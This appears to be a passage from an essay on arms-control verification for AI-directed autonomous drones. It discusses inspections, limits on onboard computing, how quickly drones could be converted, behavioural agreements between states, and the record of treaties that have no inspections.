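Inspectors would have to examine what the weapons are capable of doing. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth discuss several ways to do this in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), including intrusive inspections, limits on physical features that outsiders can see, and controls on computing hardware. Reading the software is the least promising method, because armies would fear exposing weaknesses to an enemy and the code could be changed after inspectors approved it.

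Hardware limits are more useful for restricting general AI than narrow software, because a large general model needs a bigger computer than a small drone can carry. States could agree to keep the computers on small drones too weak to run such a model, and inspectors could open a few drones at random to check. Inspectors could also look for a data link between a model at headquarters and the launchers. But limiting the drones' computers alone would not stop a general AI elsewhere from directing the drones by radio.

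Changing hardware takes longer than updating software, though perhaps not much longer. If fitting a better computer took 20 minutes per drone, 100 technicians could convert 10,000 drones in about 33 hours. But the army would first have to obtain 10,000 computers, which a rival might notice. A few weeks' warning would not stop a country determined to cheat, but it would make a surprise less likely and give the other side time to respond.

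States can also reduce the danger without verifying who controls each other's drones. Horowitz and Scharre suggested in *AI and International Stability* (2021) that governments agree on how their autonomous vehicles should behave when they meet, as the American and Soviet navies did for ships in 1972. Each side could see whether the other's drones kept their distance. Such an agreement would make an accidental flash war less likely.

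Agreements without inspections have a mixed record. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had none, and the Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret programme. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspections either, but states have largely kept to it, probably because few armies wanted the weapon. Many armies want autonomous weapons, and if they expect human operators to slow those weapons down, they will have a much stronger reason to cheat. A ban without inspections would be easiest to keep for uses that commanders themselves fear, such as letting an AI launch nuclear weapons.
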